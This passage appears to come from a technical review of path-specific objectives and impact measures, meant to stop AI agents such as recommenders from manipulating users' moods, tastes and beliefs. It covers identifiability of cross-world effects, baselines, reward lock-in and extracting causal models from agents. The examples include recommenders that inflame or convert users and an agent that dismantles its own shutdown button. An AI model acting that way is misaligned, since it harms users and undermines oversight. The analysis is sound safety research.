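A perfectly accurate score can have a similar result. Suppose an agent chooses among 100 posts, and each post's appeal and effect on the user's mood are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. The most appealing post is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in appeal, so its expected effect on mood is about $2.5\rho$ standard deviations above average. With no correlation, the agent has no systematic influence on mood. With $\rho = 0.3$, the shift is 0.75 standard deviations, or 30% of the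 shift from choosing the post with the largest effect on mood. With 10,000 posts, the shift grows to about 1.16, so better optimization of the sanctioned reward makes the side effect larger.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that such influence is possible and treat it as a failure of stability. Their method requires stability, and a correlation between appeal and harm violates it. They add that several earlier methods depended on the same condition without acknowledging it. They call this influence "incentivized side-effects" and suggest using path-specific agents to study it, since any systematic influence that remains can't come from an incentive the objective has removed.

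This answer covers the example of the correlated posts, where the score is accurate and the environment is unstable. It fits the mace example less well, because there the AI still gets credit for the player's changed opinion when its model attributes the purchase to knowledge. Even if the player's ranking were stable by any reasonable standard, so that ordinary matches rarely distorted it, the AI would still seek out the matches that did.

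### Holding the variable still

An impact measure deals with side effects directly by subtracting a penalty for moving $W$ away from its baseline value $W'$:

$$U - \lambda\,\delta(W, W')$$

Carey notes that, for any level of expected reward, this objective leads to the smallest possible change in $W$, as measured by $\delta$. When the inflaming post gets 0.7 immediate clicks, a click maximizer switches to the calm post if the penalty for anger exceeds 0.5. The path-specific agent, which scores the inflaming post 1.2 and the calm post 1.1, switches if the penalty exceeds 0.1. Combining the two methods would therefore require a smaller penalty, but any penalty brings back an instrumental control incentive on the delicate variable.

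Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the designer is worried that a recommender will manipulate people, because it lets users discover new interests and change their minds. He recommends an impact measure when the designer can specify how the variable should behave and wants to prevent any drift from that behavior. For example, politically motivated content creators might be drawing users into extremism even though the recommender has no such aim. The designer might then want the recommender to suppress those creators' posts, which an indifferent agent would have no reason to do.

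Whether an impact measure defends users in this way depends on its baseline, $W'$. If $W'$ is the opinion a user would hold after seeing only inert posts, the creators' posts move the user away from it, and the recommender gains by hiding them. If the user also hears from the creators on another website, the baseline already includes that influence, so the recommender has no reason to undo it. If $W'$ were instead the user's opinion on the first day, the recommender would gain by counteracting that influence too.

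The penalty can also be easier to compute. Both methods normally require knowing what a user's opinions would have been in a world that didn't happen. With an impact measure, a designer can avoid this by comparing the distribution of opinions under the agent's policy with the distribution under the baseline policy, since an experiment can measure both. This comparison misses changes that cancel out. If a recommender turned half the conservatives into liberals and an equal number of liberals into conservatives, the two distributions would be identical and the penalty would be zero.

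### Harm that costs nothing

A path-specific agent gives no weight to harm caused along an ignored path, however severe. If the inflaming post drove the user to despair instead of anger, it would still score 1.2, and the agent would still choose it over the calm post for an extra 0.1 clicks. A utility-indifferent agent would take apart its own shutdown button for a similarly small gain. Only stability limits the damage, and it concerns how likely harm is, so it gives little reassurance when a rare harm would be very serious.

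The agent ignores benefits in the same way. Suppose one post explains a medical condition so well that readers make better decisions for years, and another is slightly more entertaining. If the designer has declared readers' beliefs delicate, the objective doesn't count the benefit of informing them, so the agent shows the second post. A designer who wants the recommender to educate people has to reward that separately, which requires judging which changes in belief are improvements. The designer hoped to avoid that judgment by declaring beliefs delicate.

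Armstrong and Gorman note in a footnote to their post that counterfactual designs often leave bad policies available and remove only part of the incentive to choose them. When two actions have equal effects along the intended paths, the objective doesn't favor the harmless one, so the agent's choice may depend on chance details of its training. A very small impact penalty would break such ties while barely reducing reward, but it would also give the agent a slight reason to control the delicate variable.

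### What the trained policy pursues

The discussion so far assumes an agent that maximizes its objective perfectly, but training only approximates one. Carey and colleagues say that incentives predict behavior imperfectly, and only for an agent capable enough to act on them. A trained network might also score well on a path-specific objective for the wrong reasons.

Suppose that in every training example, the inflaming post earns 0.7 immediate clicks and the calm one earns 0.6. A policy that picks the more appealing post and a policy that picks whatever makes people angry would behave identically and both score 1.2, so the path-specific objective can't favor either. If inflaming posts later earn only 0.4, the first policy switches to calm posts and scores 1.1, while the second keeps making people angry and scores 0.9. More training on such cases would correct the second policy, but the designer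 would have to include them.

An agent can intend to influence something without having an instrumental control incentive to do so, because the formal definitions of intent apply to a model of what the agent believes, whereas the incentive is a property of the real situation. If a recommender wrongly learned that angry users raise its score, it could intend to make them angry even though its objective gives no credit for anger.

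An agent can also lack an incentive partway through training and acquire it later. Carey's example is a two-digit combination lock that opens only at 99. An agent that enters 8 first has no incentive to control the second digit, because the lock stays shut whatever that digit is. The incentive appears once the agent learns to enter 9 first, so observing an agent early in training could be falsely reassuring. The graphical test is more conservative. Carey shows that if a diagram rules out an incentive at one decision, with all other decisions treated as ordinary variables, no policy for those other decisions can create it.

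The result of the test still depends on what the designer treats as the agent. If the agent is a whole Q-learning system and its utility is future reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. If the agent is only the part of the system that picks the action with the highest estimated reward, its utility is that estimate, and its influence on the next state counts as a side effect. Carey stresses that the physical system is the same in both descriptions, so any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward. A designer could therefore remove an incentive from the diagram by redrawing it, without changing what the system does.

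To make an agent ignore its effect on people's preferences, a designer needs either the agent's causal model of that effect or an account of how the preferences would develop naturally. Carey observed in 2024 that most leading AI systems did not use explicit causal models. He cites a theorem by Richens and Everitt which implies that an agent must have learned something about causal structure if it performs well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment. But real systems don't adapt to every change, and what they have learned may be spread over millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or edit it. Learning how users' preferences would develop without a recommender's influence requires data that may be expensive to obtain.

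## Can the effect along one path be learned from data?

A designer might be unable to calculate a path-specific score even with unlimited records of users and the ability to run any experiment on them. The score is the reward one action would bring if the delicate state were what it would have been under a different action. Nobody can take both actions with the same user at the same moment, and trying them one after the other doesn't help, because a user who sees the second post has already seen the first.

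### Three kinds of causal question

Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Carey illustrates them with a garden sprinkler that is on half the time. The grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Seeing healthy grass therefore raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 50% to 90%, which is an association. Transplanting healthy grass into the garden is an intervention, and it leaves the probability at 50% because the grass doesn't affect the sprinkler.

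The third rung concerns what would have happened to the same grass under the other setting. One such question is how often the sprinkler does harm, meaning that the grass would be healthy with the sprinkler off and unhealthy with it on. The sprinkler might harm 10% of patches and help the other 90%. Or it could harm none, if 80% of patches need water, 10% are healthy either way and 10% are never healthy. In both cases, 90% of patches are healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off, so no experiment with the sprinkler can distinguish between them.

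The reason, according to *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), is that no experiment can give a person a treatment and also withhold it from them. In the notation of potential responses, each subscript marks a different hypothetical world. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* notes that probabilities for observations and interventions never involve more than one such world. A path-specific score involves two, one for the action and one for the baseline. Carey therefore classifies path-specific effects as "cross-world" quantities, which belong on the third rung.

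Some cross-world quantities can still be pieced together from separate experiments. A small invented example shows why a path-specific score sometimes can't.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

A recommender shows a user post 0 or post 1. The user then opens the sports section or the politics section, develops a taste for whatever is in it, and clicks if the section matches their taste. Let $A$ be the post, $W$ the section, $Z$ the taste and $R$ the reward, and let $e$ be a fair coin that stands for everything else that affects the user's choice. In both models, $Z = W$, and $R$ is 1 if $W = Z$ and 0 otherwise. The models differ in how the user picks a section:

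$$\text{No-effect model: } W = e \qquad\qquad \text{Reversal model: } W = A \oplus e$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that $W$ is 1 when exactly one of $A$ and $e$ is 1. In the no-effect model, the post doesn't change what any user opens. In the reversal model, every user who would have opened sports after post 0 opens politics after post 1, and vice versa.

Every experiment gives the same results in both models. Whichever post the designer shows, half the users open each section and all of them click. If the designer picks the section, that determines the user's taste, and the user clicks. If the designer could set the user's taste directly, half the users would click after either post. Setting several variables at once doesn't distinguish the models either.

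Now let taste be the delicate state and post 0 the baseline. To score post 1, the designer needs to know which section the user would open after post 1 and what taste the same user would have after post 0.

| Model | Coin | Section after post 1 | Taste after post 0 | Score of post 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | Sports | Sports | 1 |
| No effect | 1 | Politics | Politics | 1 |
| Reversal | 0 | Politics | Sports | 0 |
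| Reversal | 1 | Sports | Politics | 0 |

Post 0 scores 1 in both models. If post 1 also earned 0.3 clicks directly, it would score 1.3 in the no-effect model and 0.3 in the reversal model. A path-specific agent should then show post 1 in the no-effect model and post 0 in the reversal model, but its designer could not learn from any data which model is correct.

### The recanting witness

The section causes the problem because it affects clicks both directly and through taste, and only its direct influence counts toward the score. The calculation therefore needs the section as it would be after post 1 for the direct path and as it would be after post 0 for the path through taste.

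Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a "recanting witness", because it changes its story from one path to the other. A variable $W$ is a recanting witness if three paths exist:

- a sanctioned path from the action to $W$
- a sanctioned path from $W$ to the reward
- an ignored path from $W$ to the reward

If a graph contains a recanting witness, the path-specific effect is not identifiable, meaning that even the results of all possible experiments would not determine it. The effect is identifiable if there is no recanting witness and no hidden cause affects two of the variables.

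Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for pneumonia and painkillers for headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know the effect of AZT on survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. This effect is not identifiable because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, which makes it a recanting witness.

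The same question about painkillers has an answer, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. If $a$ means taking AZT and $a^*$ means not taking it, the chance of survival $s$ in the hypothetical situation is

$$\sum_h P(s \mid do(a, h))\; P(h \mid do(a^*))$$

where $h$ is whether the patient has headaches. The first factor comes from an experiment that gives patients AZT and controls their headaches, and the second from an experiment that withholds AZT and records how often headaches occur. Each factor describes a single world, and no variable needs two values.

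The earlier example of the calm and inflaming posts has no witness, because the first post changes the user's mood directly. But the general delicate decision problem has one whenever it lasts more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues identify it as $S_1$, the robust state after the first action. The objective counts the effect of $S_1$ on later rewards but not its effect on the next delicate state $Z_2$. Removing the arrow from $S_1$ to $Z_2$ usually wouldn't help, because the agent's next action responds to $S_1$ and affects both the reward and $Z_2$.

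Farquhar and colleagues appear to reverse the criterion when they restate it, so that identification fails when there is no such variable. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* agrees with the original. The slip doesn't affect Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion that path-specific objectives are generally not identifiable from experiments beyond a single step.

If nothing happens by chance, the effect along one path can be learned from data even when there is a witness. In the ice-cream problem, for example, one run with barging and one with waiting are enough to answer every cross-world question. Real users are less predictable, so this condition doesn't hold for them.

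### Counting all of a variable's influence or none of it

One response is to choose an objective that experiments can identify. Avin and colleagues show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. The designer can count or ignore the whole effect that passes through the section a user opens, but can't count the direct part of that effect and ignore the part that runs through taste.

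*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) shows the same limit by splitting a total effect into four paths. With the variables renamed, the action can affect the reward directly, through taste alone, through the section alone, or through the section and then taste. Experiments can identify the effects along the paths that avoid the section, given the usual assumptions about hidden causes. They can also identify the combined effect of the two paths through the section, but not how much each contributes.

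Both identifiable options have a drawback. If the designer counts all influence through the section, the recommender is again rewarded for steering users toward reading that changes their tastes. If the designer ignores all of it, the section becomes part of the delicate state. With the extra 0.3 clicks, post 1 then scores 1.3 in both models, and the designer can estimate that score. But the recommender is not rewarded for leading people to a section they would enjoy more. In a long task, most of what an agent achieves comes through later states of the world, so this second objective would count little more than the immediate effects of each action.

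### Assumptions about two worlds at once

A designer who wants to keep the original objective can assume what experiments can't show, namely how a user's behavior after one action relates to the same user's behavior after another. In the two-model example, different assumptions lead to different scores for post 1, even without the extra 0.3 clicks:

| Assumption about the section the user opens | Score of post 1 |
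|---|---|
| The choices after the two posts are independent | 0.5 |
| Post 1 never moves a user from politics to sports | 1 |
| Post 1 reverses every user's choice | 0 |

The second assumption, called monotonicity, is that post 1 never moves anyone away from politics. Half the users open politics after either post, so under this assumption post 1 can't move anyone toward politics either, and every user would make the same choice after either post. All three assumptions fit the data perfectly.

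Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception to their result. In a linear model, an action changes the witness by the same amount for everyone. If a post makes every user read for two more minutes, and each minute directly brings 0.1 clicks, the sanctioned path through reading time contributes 0.2 clicks. The designer doesn't need to know how any particular user would have behaved without the post, because the difference is always two minutes. But a post is unlikely to affect every user equally.

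Effects without a recanting witness also depend on an assumption about two worlds. In the AZT calculation, multiplying the two factors is valid only if a patient's tendency to get headaches without the drug is independent of how they would fare if the researcher gave them the drug and fixed whether they had headaches. A hidden weakness that causes headaches and lowers survival would violate this. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists an assumption of this kind among the three required even for an effect in which the troublesome variable stays at its baseline value throughout. The other two are that every patient had some chance of either treatment, and that the data include the common causes that would otherwise distort the comparison.

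Critics object to cross-world quantities because, as Carey explains, identifying them requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. A designer who relies on such an assumption can claim that the score is right if the assumption holds, and has to defend the assumption with knowledge about how users make decisions.

### Simulators and learned models of users

In a simulator, the designer can try both actions on the same user by reusing the same random numbers. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this, noting that simulated environments let the designer assume the independence needed to identify the effect.

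The resulting score is exact for the simulated user, but it applies to a real user only if the simulator models the cross-world relationship correctly. The no-effect and reversal models could both serve as simulators. Both would pass any test that compared their output with real users' behavior, but they would score post 1 differently. Passing such tests therefore doesn't show that a simulator's scores are correct.

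The same problem arises with Carroll and colleagues' preference model, which estimates how users' preferences would have developed under a different recommender. Two networks could predict the recorded choices equally well but give different estimates of those preferences. The designer can claim that the estimate follows from the recorded choices and an assumed model of how people choose and how their preferences change.

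The objective can still remove the incentive it was meant to remove when the estimate is inaccurate. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their approximations will sometimes be wrong, but argue that all of them still remove the instrumental control incentive. A designer with a poor simulator can therefore claim that the agent has no incentive to change users' tastes, provided the filled-in values don't depend on the action. But the agent may choose worse posts than it would with an accurate score.

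### Bounds

Experiments that can't determine a score may still limit it to a range. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of users who open politics after post 0 and post 1. Without the extra clicks, post 1 scores 1 for users who would open the same section after either post and 0 for everyone else. The average score must lie in the range

$$|p_0 + p_1 - 1| \;\le\; \text{score of post 1} \;\le\; 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

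When both shares are one half, as in the example, the range runs from 0 to 1 and is uninformative. If instead 90% of users open politics after post 0 and 95% after post 1, the range is 0.85 to 0.95. It is narrower because most users open politics after either post, so few hidden reversals are possible.

A range is enough when every value in it leads to the same decision. With 0.3 extra clicks, post 1 scores between 1.15 and 1.25, so it beats post 0's score of 1 whatever the true model is. With 0.1 extra clicks, the range is 0.95 to 1.05, and the data can't determine which post is better. If monotonicity also holds, the score is 1.05, the top of the range, and post 1 is better.

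*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats both experiments and assumptions as ways to tighten bounds, and assigns each a cost. One candidate in its example is the probability that physical activity causes diabetes in someone who would otherwise not have it. No trial can measure this probability, but a researcher may set it to zero based on medical knowledge. The cost then represents the commitment to that assumption.

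Bounds give a designer the most defensible claim about the original objective because they can rely on fewer untestable assumptions. They are probably least useful in long tasks, where each step adds another unknown relationship between what happened and what would have happened.

### Random draws instead of the user's own value

Research on causal mediation, which studies how treatments work through intermediate variables, also offers alternative effects to estimate. One is an interventional effect, which replaces the taste this particular user would have had at the baseline with one drawn at random from the tastes that similar users have at the baseline. The score then depends only on how common each taste is, which an experiment can measure.

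Farquhar and colleagues' practical baselines resemble this. Their policy baseline draws the delicate state from its distribution under the default policy, given the current state. In the two-model example, this draw is a fair coin flip, independent of the section the user opens. Both posts then score 0.5 in both models, and with the extra 0.3 clicks, post 1 scores 0.8 in both.

The designer can now estimate the score, but it differs from the exact path-specific objective. Even post 0's score drops from 1 to 0.5, because the calculation often pairs a user who reads sports with a taste for politics. In the reversal model, the recommender would choose post 1, although the exact objective favors post 0. Drawing from users with very similar histories makes such mismatches rarer, but can't eliminate them when chance affects what users do after the post.

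The designer still needs to know how users behave for each combination of section and taste. In this example, section and taste always match unless someone sets them by hand, so ordinary records contain no users who read sports and prefer politics. The game that promoted an expensive mace lacked data for the same reason.

An interventional effect measures how an action would perform on average if users' tastes were distributed as they would have been under the default policy. This may be enough for a recommender that serves millions of people, but it doesn't show what any one user would have done.

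### Splitting the action

A designer can also divide the action into parts that can be changed separately. Suppose a post's text determines whether people find it interesting and its picture determines whether it makes them angry. The designer can then combine the inflammatory post's text with the calm post's picture and count the clicks. The resulting change in clicks is a separable effect. An experiment can measure it without any cross-world assumption, because someone could actually publish the combined post.

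It is hard to find parts that each affect only one path. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) warns that when the treatment affects a variable that influences both the intermediate variable and the outcome, separable effects no longer isolate what passes through the intermediate variable. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. In the two-model example, the post affects clicks only through the section, so splitting the post into text and picture wouldn't separate the section's direct influence from its influence through taste. The designer could claim to know what the redesigned post does, but couldn't claim that the recommender's score leaves out its influence on taste.

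Decoupled approval works because it splits the agent's decision in this way, into an action that affects the feedback mechanism and a query that affects the supervisor's opinion. The rating depends on both the mechanism and the opinion, but neither has to take two values at once. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses "realizability" for whether physical operations can produce samples of a counterfactual outcome. Decoupled approval produces such a sample at every step. A recommender could do the same only if it could affect what a user reads next without affecting the tastes that develop from the reading.

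## What happens when the causal graph or the baseline is wrong?

Identification can fail even when the causal graph is correct. The designer can also leave out a variable, miss an arrow, or pick a baseline that doesn't suit the user. In all of these cases the computation still produces a score, and the designer can't tell from the score that something is wrong.

### A missing variable

In the two-post example, the inflaming post led to 0.4 more later clicks than the calm one, all through the user's anger. Suppose instead that anger accounts for only 0.1 of those 0.4 clicks, and habit for the other 0.3, because the post gets the user used to checking the site many times a day. The designer has declared mood delicate but did not consider habit.

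| First post | Clicks now | Later clicks at the baseline mood | Added through habit | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Inflaming, habit declared delicate | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Inflaming, habit overlooked | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The inflaming post now wins by 0.1. The guarantee for mood still holds, since no path runs through mood in the cut graph, but the cut removed only a quarter of the post's 0.4 gain. The post wins whenever more than 0.2 of that gain comes through habit.

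The harm from this oversight depends on how the designer computes the score. If the simulated users don't form habits, the extra 0.3 never appears, and the agent shows the calm post. The extra clicks do appear when the designer uses real users or a network trained on their records, because habits affect those clicks even if no one has named habits as a variable. A more realistic simulator can make the agent behave worse unless the designer also extends the list of delicate variables.

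A designer can look for missing variables by checking whether the inflaming post still raises later clicks among users whose mood it didn't change. If it does, the graph may be missing a variable, but the check wouldn't identify the cause, and these users may differ from the rest in other ways. Farquhar and colleagues list discovering the graph among the main obstacles to using their method, because in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables.

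### A missing arrow

The designer may have the right variables and still connect them wrongly. Carey gives a minimal example with a decision $D$ that is 0 or 1, a variable $W$ that always equals $D$, and a utility $U$. Two models describe the same situation:

$$\text{First model: } U = W + D \qquad\qquad \text{Second model: } U = 2D$$

Both diagrams predict a utility of 0 when $D = 0$ and 2 when $D = 1$. Only the first has an arrow from $W$ to $U$, so only it admits an instrumental control incentive on $W$. Carey points out that either diagram would have counted as causal under some earlier work on influence diagrams.

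If $D = 1$ is the inflaming post, $D = 0$ is the baseline and $W$ is anger, the path-specific score of the inflaming post is 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. A designer who wrongly uses the second model gives the agent full credit for the anger while believing that anger has no effect on clicks. The designer can't detect the error from records of posts, moods and clicks, because anger always accompanies the inflaming post. An experiment that changed users' moods without changing the posts would let the designer detect it, but would require upsetting people on purpose or finding a way to calm them down.

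Carey notes that if another party observes an agent's policy and responds strategically, the policy can have effects along paths that aren't in the original graph. Suppose content creators notice that a path-specific recommender favors posts with high immediate appeal. They learn to write inflammatory posts that earn 0.7 clicks immediately, enough to beat the calm post by 1.2 to 1.1. The recommender's policy has changed the available posts, which the designer's graph treats as fixed.

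A fixed causal graph can't describe some situations. An angry user might leave the site, after which their mood has no effect on clicks, or join its forum, where their mood affects what other users read. So the arrows out of mood depend on what the user did earlier. Carey suggests that a probability tree, which branches at each event, may describe such cases better than a causal graph, but the graphical test for incentives doesn't apply to trees.

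In Carey's view, the test is most useful when experts know which variables affect which others but not how strongly. This is often true of the parts of a system that designers build themselves, such as the connection between a reward program and the agent, but less often of users' minds. But with abundant experimental data, designers might be able to measure some safety properties directly and wouldn't need the test.

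### Baselines that move and baselines that stay put

In Farquhar and colleagues' general definitions, all three baselines start from the delicate state at the moment of decision. This lets an agent adapt to events, as when the ice-cream agent took the short way after an accident had cleared the path. But it also makes each side effect part of the next baseline.

Suppose a user clicks on 53% of sports posts and 50% of political ones. An election makes political posts more appealing for ten days, adding 5 percentage points to their click rate, so a recommender that ignores its own effect on the user's tastes shows political posts. Each one also raises the user's interest in politics by 1 point. When the election ends, the user clicks on 60% of political posts.

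| Baseline | Politics after the election | Sports after the election | The recommender shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every day | 60% | 53% | Politics |
| Kept at the first day | 50% | 53% | Sports |

With a daily baseline reset, the recommender keeps showing politics and the user's interest in it keeps growing. The objective never rewards this growth, but each morning it counts the user's current taste as their own, including the part the recommender produced.

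A baseline that never resets avoids this. Farquhar and colleagues used one in the fixed-value version of their recommender experiment, which held preferences at their initial values. But such a baseline can work poorly when people change for their own reasons. Suppose the same user stops following sports after moving to another country and now clicks on only 20% of sports posts. The recommender still scores those posts at 53%, so it shows them and gets a 20% click rate, when it could have gotten at least 50% with politics.

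To avoid both errors, the designer would have to separate the changes that the recommender caused from other changes. A policy baseline that began on the user's first day would do this in principle. But it would have to simulate years of the user's life under a trusted policy, including the move abroad, and any error in the simulation could grow with every step. Resetting the baseline once a month is a compromise in which each reset adds the past month's influence to the baseline.

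It also matters when the designer records the baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him one has a reward of −100 by his original standards and 100 by his new ones. Over three steps, an agent that uses his standards at each moment gets −100, 100 and 100, so it converts him, while an agent that always uses his original standards never shows him any.

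If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his standards, the same rule makes the agent show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he loses interest by chance, the agent shows him more and converts him back, even though he now objects. Recording his preferences again might not help, because a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories. The paper calls this "reward lock-in".

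Even an accurate baseline can lead to a bad outcome. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that scores his future by his present ambition encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet and is miserable from then on. Scoring his future by what he would have wanted without the assistant doesn't help, because he would still have had the ambition but not acted on it.

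### One system, two diagrams

The result of the graphical test also depends on which part of a system the designer calls the agent, as the Q-learning example showed. In that example, which Carey credits to Paul Christiano, a diagram of the whole system admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state, but a diagram of only the part that picks the action with the highest estimated reward does not.

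In the example of the two posts, the incentive to anger users enters through the system's learned estimates. After training on ordinary clicks, the system estimates 1.1 clicks for the calm post and 1.3 for the inflaming one. The 1.3 includes 0.4 clicks that earlier users made because they were angry. The diagram of the action-picking part has no path from the current user's mood to this estimate, so a designer would find no path to cut, and the system would still pick the inflaming post. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the path-specific score to the rewards the system learns from, which lowers the 1.3 to 0.9.

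A more detailed diagram might not help. Carey considers treating the estimator as a second decision-maker whose goal is to predict reward accurately, and finds that the same variables still pass the test. Another approach identifies agents by checking which mechanisms in a system would adapt if the consequences of their outputs changed. This could reduce the designer's freedom to redraw the agent's boundary, but the result still depends on which variables the analyst classifies as mechanisms.

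Carey thinks researchers should start from a safety problem, such as keeping a system under control, and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. He notes that only a handful of studies had turned these concepts into practical experiments by 2024.

### The designer's graph and the agent's

The designer's graph determines which effects count toward the score, but the effects an agent can exploit depend on what it has learned. A network that has learned about habits from millions of users can profit from those habits even if the designer never considered them. It would therefore help if designers could extract the causal graph from the agent.

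Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that for some agents, the causal structure of everything that affects their utility can in principle be worked out from their choices. This holds for an agent that keeps making good decisions, without retraining, under a large enough set of known changes to its environment.

In a simple example of the method, an agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing whether a hidden variable is 0 or 1. An experimenter announces that they will set the variable to 1 with probability $q$ and otherwise leave it alone. If the agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 when $q$ reaches 0.375, the two outcomes must be equally likely at that point. The variable's probability $p$ of being 1 without intervention therefore satisfies $0.375 + 0.625\,p = 0.5$, which gives $p = 0.2$. Richens and Everitt apply this method to mixtures of interventions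 on many variables, and recover both the probabilities and the arrows between the variables.

Three features of the theorem limit its use for path-specific objectives:

- It covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility through the environment. A recommender's posts affect clicks through the user, so its task falls outside the proof. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, because the assumption mainly simplifies the argument.
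- If the agent is good but not optimal, the recovered graph may omit weak arrows. A post that changes a user's tastes very slightly has a weak arrow to those tastes, and the change can still add up over thousands of posts.
- The recovered model answers questions about interventions. A path-specific score usually asks what the same user would have done under two different actions, which such a model can't settle without further assumptions.

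A second result covers agents that act on their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals. Suppose that for every such goal the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. The researchers show how to estimate the probability $P$ of any transition from one state to another by giving the agent a choice between two goals and noting which it pursues. The error is at most

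$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the error for an event with a 50% chance is at most 0.11. For an event with a 1% chance, it is at most 0.022, more than twice the event's probability. The recovered model could therefore give the event zero probability and still meet the guarantee. If one user in a hundred reacts to a post with despair, a designer could not rely on the model to include that reaction.

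Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of subgoals. Richens and colleagues therefore see their method as a way to obtain the accurate models that many safety proposals need, and they name path-specific objectives as one of those proposals. The models should be most accurate for agents that can carry out long plans, which also cause the most concern.

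However, the recovered model may lack the causal arrows a designer needs. If one variable affects another within the same time step, the transition probabilities are usually consistent with either direction. An agent can plan perfectly without learning which direction is correct, but a path-specific score may depend on it. Suppose the inflaming post makes users angry and keeps them on the site longer, and the longer sessions lead to 0.4 more clicks later.

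| What happens within the session | Path-specific total for the inflaming post | The agent shows |
|---|---|---|
| The post makes users angry, and anger keeps them on the site | 0.9 | The calm post |
| The post keeps users on the site, and long sessions make them angry | 1.3 | The inflaming post |

In the first case, the extra clicks come through mood, so the objective excludes them. In the second, anger is a by-product of the long session, so the objective counts all 0.4. If anger and session length always rise together, an agent could predict later clicks equally well with either model.

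Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its policy may contain no information about transition probabilities. This suggests that designers can't count on extracting a world model from the myopic agents that decoupled approval and MONA aim to produce. For the agents it covers, the main theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment. A recommender never does, because it can't observe users' beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partially observed environments.

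### Informing and manipulating

Even with an accurate causal graph, a designer may be unable to make the most important distinction, such as the one between teaching and propaganda. Both change what people believe, so the agent gets credit for both if the designer keeps the arrow from messages to beliefs, and for neither if the designer cuts it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that formal structure alone may not be enough to identify the right objective for an AI. The paper represents a person by a single "cognitive state" that contains everything affecting their judgments, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The state can change, and each state has its own reward function. The objective may not be identifiable from this structure because a different story about the same numbers can change our view of what the AI should do.

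Bob's rewards could also describe a harmless case. Suppose a woman dreads exercise and rates the first session −100, but someone who exercises regularly rates each session 100 and is glad to have started. The causal graph and rewards are the same as in Bob's case, so any rule based only on them must treat the two cases alike. Yet most people would object to an AI that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while many would welcome one that persuaded the woman to exercise.

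The paper compares eight objectives for an AI whose actions may change the person it serves. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the person judges each step.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores the objections of earlier selves |
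| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives no credit for helping people develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often allows little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, one step at a time | Still rewards immediate influence such as clickbait |
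| Privileged reward | One version that someone has chosen as correct | Requires a moral judgment about which version that is |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

The paper groups path-specific objectives and the method of penalizing estimated preference shifts with the natural shifts reward. This grouping fits a baseline policy of doing nothing. An educational assistant with this objective would get no credit for leading a student to value a subject they would otherwise have ignored.

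The last objective avoids deciding which influence is legitimate. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every version $\theta$ of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making another worse off. Bob's original self would veto any policy that shows him conspiracy theories. But the woman who dreads exercise would also veto any attempt to persuade her, so the rule blocks good influence along with bad. The paper concludes that a fully satisfactory objective may not exist, but it offers grounds for cautious optimism, since people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

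Suppose a health service rewards an agent when people book a screening test, and every message works by changing what they believe about their own risk. A defender of path-specific objectives can argue that "beliefs" is too coarse a variable here. Pearl's construction lets a designer select individual arrows in the causal graph, so the designer could count a message's effect on beliefs through the evidence it contains and ignore its effect through fear.

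| Message | People who book | Score with all influence on beliefs ignored | Score with only the fear path ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
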